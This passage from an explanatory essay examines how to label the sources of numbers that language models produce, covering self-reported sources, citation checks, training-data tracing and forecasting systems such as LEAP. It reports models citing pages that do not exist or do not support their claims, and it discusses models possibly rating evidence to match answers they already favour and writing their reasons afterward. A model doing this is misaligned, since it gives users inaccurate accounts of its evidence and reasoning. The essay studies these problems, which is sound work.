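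So the model's report depended on a trace left by the process of answering, as a useful source label must, and not on rereading the document and guessing. But Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that such reports are generally accurate, and they analysed only conversations in which the original answer and report were the expected ones. They also can't tell whether the trace records that the document was used or only that it was available. When a document says that the capital of France is Paris, the models name it as the source, although they would have answered "Paris" without it.

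This overlap between documents and training is also difficult for other methods. According to *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), several of them rely on documents that contradict what the model learned in training. Such tests show which source the model follows when the two conflict, but medical documents mostly agree with the textbooks. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), all the existing methods tested performed close to chance at labelling the two sources correctly.

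### How often citations hold up

A citation would matter more than the model's report about itself if it led to a page that supported the claim, but the page must first exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and research systems. Between 5 and 18 percent did not open, depending on the system. Between 3 and 13 percent also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, and probably never existed.

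In a second test with questions from 32 fields, healthcare and medicine was a weak area for all three models. There, 17.4 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's addresses failed, compared with 7.1 percent for GPT-5.1 and 5.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Rao and colleagues gave the models a small program that checks addresses, the share of failures fell below 1 percent.

Checking that a cited page supports the claim is harder. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports, then compared the reports' claims with the cited pages. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and more than 80 percent of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the claims only 39 to 77 percent of the time.

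The share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 when the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 to 150. A long list of references is therefore a poor reason to trust a report.

These figures may somewhat overstate the failures. Another language model did the judging, after the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so if the citation was intended only for the last sentence, the others could count as failures. Even so, a hospital should not accept "retrieved document" as a label until somebody has opened the document.

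### Tracing an answer to training text

If no document was retrieved, the next best evidence might be the text the model learned from. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that searches the complete training data of the OLMo models, several trillion words and word fragments, and highlights passages that appear word for word in an answer. It works within a conversation, but it needs the full training data, which most companies do not release.

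A match between a sentence in a model's answer and a training document shows only that the model had the chance to learn the sentence there. The same fact may appear in many other documents in different words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it describes such matches as linking an answer to its "memorised origins". For a probability, a match is almost worthless, since "60 percent" must occur millions of times in the training data.

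Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how much the model's error on a particular output would change if one training example, z, counted slightly more:

influence of z = rate of change of the error on the output as the weight of z increases

This is like the slope of a sensitivity function, with a training document in place of a probability. A large value would suggest that the document mattered. But the calculation takes a lot of computation. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) mentions an application to a dataset of a billion words and word fragments, while OLMoTrace searches trillions. Also, a list of a thousand documents that each had a small effect on the model would not tell a physician why it gave a probability of .60.

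### Letting a model fill in a network

A language model can also serve as one expert among others, with a conventional program doing the calculation. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested this on 80 published Bayesian networks in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. They gave each model the structure of a network, asked for its conditional probabilities one at a time, and rescaled the replies to add up to one. Most of the models came closer to the published tables than assigning equal probabilities did. Estimates based on next-word probabilities did worse than random numbers.

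The researchers then combined the model's estimates with data by treating each estimate as a set of imaginary cases, as Spiegelhalter and colleagues did with the cardiologists' opinions. Spiegelhalter and colleagues based the number of cases on the width of each cardiologist's range, but the researchers using the language model chose the number themselves. A label should therefore record the number and who chose it.

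Using the language model's output helped most when data were scarce. In one comparison on nine datasets, with only ten training cases each, it raised the average classification score from .63 to .70, where 1 is perfect. With the full training data, the score rose only from .71 to .72.

Nafar and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen the published networks in training and reproduced their numbers. The overall results also didn't change when the models gave only a number, without reasoning. Individual numbers may have changed, but the written reasons apparently didn't improve accuracy. Quoting those reasons as the evidence for an estimate would be misleading, so the honest label is "language model's estimate, no evidence recorded".

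### A forecast of Apple's share price

LEAP, a forecasting system from 2026, goes further and asks a language model to judge each piece of evidence separately. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, print the full record of a forecast of the highest price that Apple's shares would reach on 23 January 2026. The system works as follows:

1. A search program collects pages dated before the forecast.
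2. LEAP sets a prior. Here it used the latest seven daily highs, which gave a mean of $250.74 and a standard deviation of $7.52. If a question has no such history, the language model supplies the prior without seeing any of the evidence.
3. The model reads one page at a time, without access to the others. It extracts a value and describes the page, for example as a direct report from a good source.
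4. A fixed table turns this description into a standard deviation. A direct report starts at 8 percent of the value and a loosely related page at 45 percent, and the table then adjusts for the quality of the source and similar features.
5. LEAP keeps one page from each source and rejects any value more than four standard deviations from the prior. It rejected a page with a price of $190, which was an analyst's target and not a forecast for that day.
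6. A formula averages the prior and the remaining values, each weighted by one divided by the square of its standard deviation.
7. LEAP removes each page in turn and recalculates, to show how much that page changed the forecast.

The prior received 57.5 percent of the weight. A page with the previous day's high (E1) received 20.7 percent, and a Nasdaq quote of a recent opening price (E5) received 21.2 percent. The other fifteen pages together received less than 1 percent. The forecast was $250.16 with a standard deviation of $5.70, and the actual high was $249.41. A single prompt with the same evidence had produced a slightly closer forecast of $249.00.

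These numbers deserve quite different labels:

| Number | Origin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of 250.74 ± 7.52 | Calculation from seven daily highs | Market data |
| E1's value, 250.74 | A page read by the model | Retrieved document; may repeat the prior |
| E5's value, 247.65 | A page read by the model | Retrieved document; an opening price and not a high |
| Standard deviations of E1 and E5, 12.54 and 12.40 | The model's description of each page and the developers' table | Model's judgment and developers' convention |
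| Rejection limit of four standard deviations | The developers | Default |
| Forecast of 250.16 ± 5.70 | The formula | Calculated from the other entries |

The record shows that the prior and E1 have exactly the same value, so LEAP may have counted one price twice. Its check for repeated sources compares pages only with each other and would not catch this. Without E1, the forecast would be almost the same, at about $250.00, but the standard deviation would rise to $6.40. Double counting would therefore have made the forecast look more certain than it should. Readers could not find such an error in a forecast from a single prompt.

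For questions with a list of possible answers, the table similarly assigns probabilities to verbal judgments. When the model judges that a page strongly supports an option, LEAP typically uses probabilities of .85 and .15, a likelihood ratio of 5.7, before any adjustments. MYCIN did the reverse, translating a number into the phrase "strongly suggestive evidence". LEAP's developers set these values before the final tests and don't cite a study for them. Their exact size seems to matter little. The average Brier score went from .206 to .217 when the strength of all the evidence was halved, and to .214 when it was doubled.

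The prior matters much more. In a test on 60 questions, LEAP had a Brier score of .206, compared with .269 for a single prompt. It also cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from .184 to .088. Without the prior, LEAP's Brier score was .281, worse than the single prompt's. So when the prior comes from the language model alone, LEAP's most important input can be an undocumented judgment.

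### Whether the evidence came first

The argument for such hybrids is that the final number is computed from the listed judgments. Anyone can remove a page, run the formula again and get the same result the developers would. Like Shafer's probability for the older room, LEAP's forecast is a constructed judgment, and a critic can dispute its parts one at a time. When LEAP found no usable evidence about the date of a piece of writing, it gave each of the four options a probability of .25, while the single prompt gave .63 to a wrong date.

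One objection to these ratings is that the language model may already favour an answer and rate the evidence to match. Showing the model one page at a time hides the other pages but not what it learned in training. Of the 347 questions in Chen and colleagues' full set, 190 were about existing facts rather than future events, so the model could have seen some of the answers before. It might then rate a page as "strong support" because the page agrees with an answer it would have given anyway.

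This objection has more force against systems in which the language model also updates the probability. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster in which the model keeps a record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and any open questions, and rewrites it after each search. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the probability rose to .65 when the model found that the US president had ordered the change, and it stayed there through several inconclusive searches. In the last step it dropped to .28 without any new search result. The model had added a reason to its record, that the site used fixed map images which take years to update.

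The forecast was right, since the site did not make the change in time. Murphy interprets the drop as the model finally connecting two things it had already noticed. That may be true, but the record would look the same if the number had dropped first and the model had then written a reason for it. *AlphaBet* (2026) prints the instructions for a similar forecaster, which include the warning that citing a source is "NOT semantic proof of evidence use".

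Keeping the record improved forecasts by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale where a constant forecast of .5 earns 50 points and perfect forecasts earn 100. It made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. Murphy also tried having the model rate how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, then using Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability from those ratings. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, while the model's own updates scored 70.4.

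Chen and colleagues found that explicit arithmetic helped, but Murphy found that it hurt. The two studies used different questions and ways of turning evidence into numbers. They also used different baselines. Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt, while Murphy compared explicit arithmetic with a model that kept a careful record. It is therefore unclear whether users must give up accuracy to get a calculation they can inspect.

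The objection that a model may choose its answer before weighing the evidence is weak when the model only copies a figure from a page, because anyone can check the page. It is much stronger when the model gives a verdict such as "strong support". Researchers could test these verdicts the same way they test hints, by reversing what a page reports or hiding the names in it, then asking the model to judge it again. If the model still reports "strong support" for an answer when the page now contradicts it, the verdict did not come from the page.
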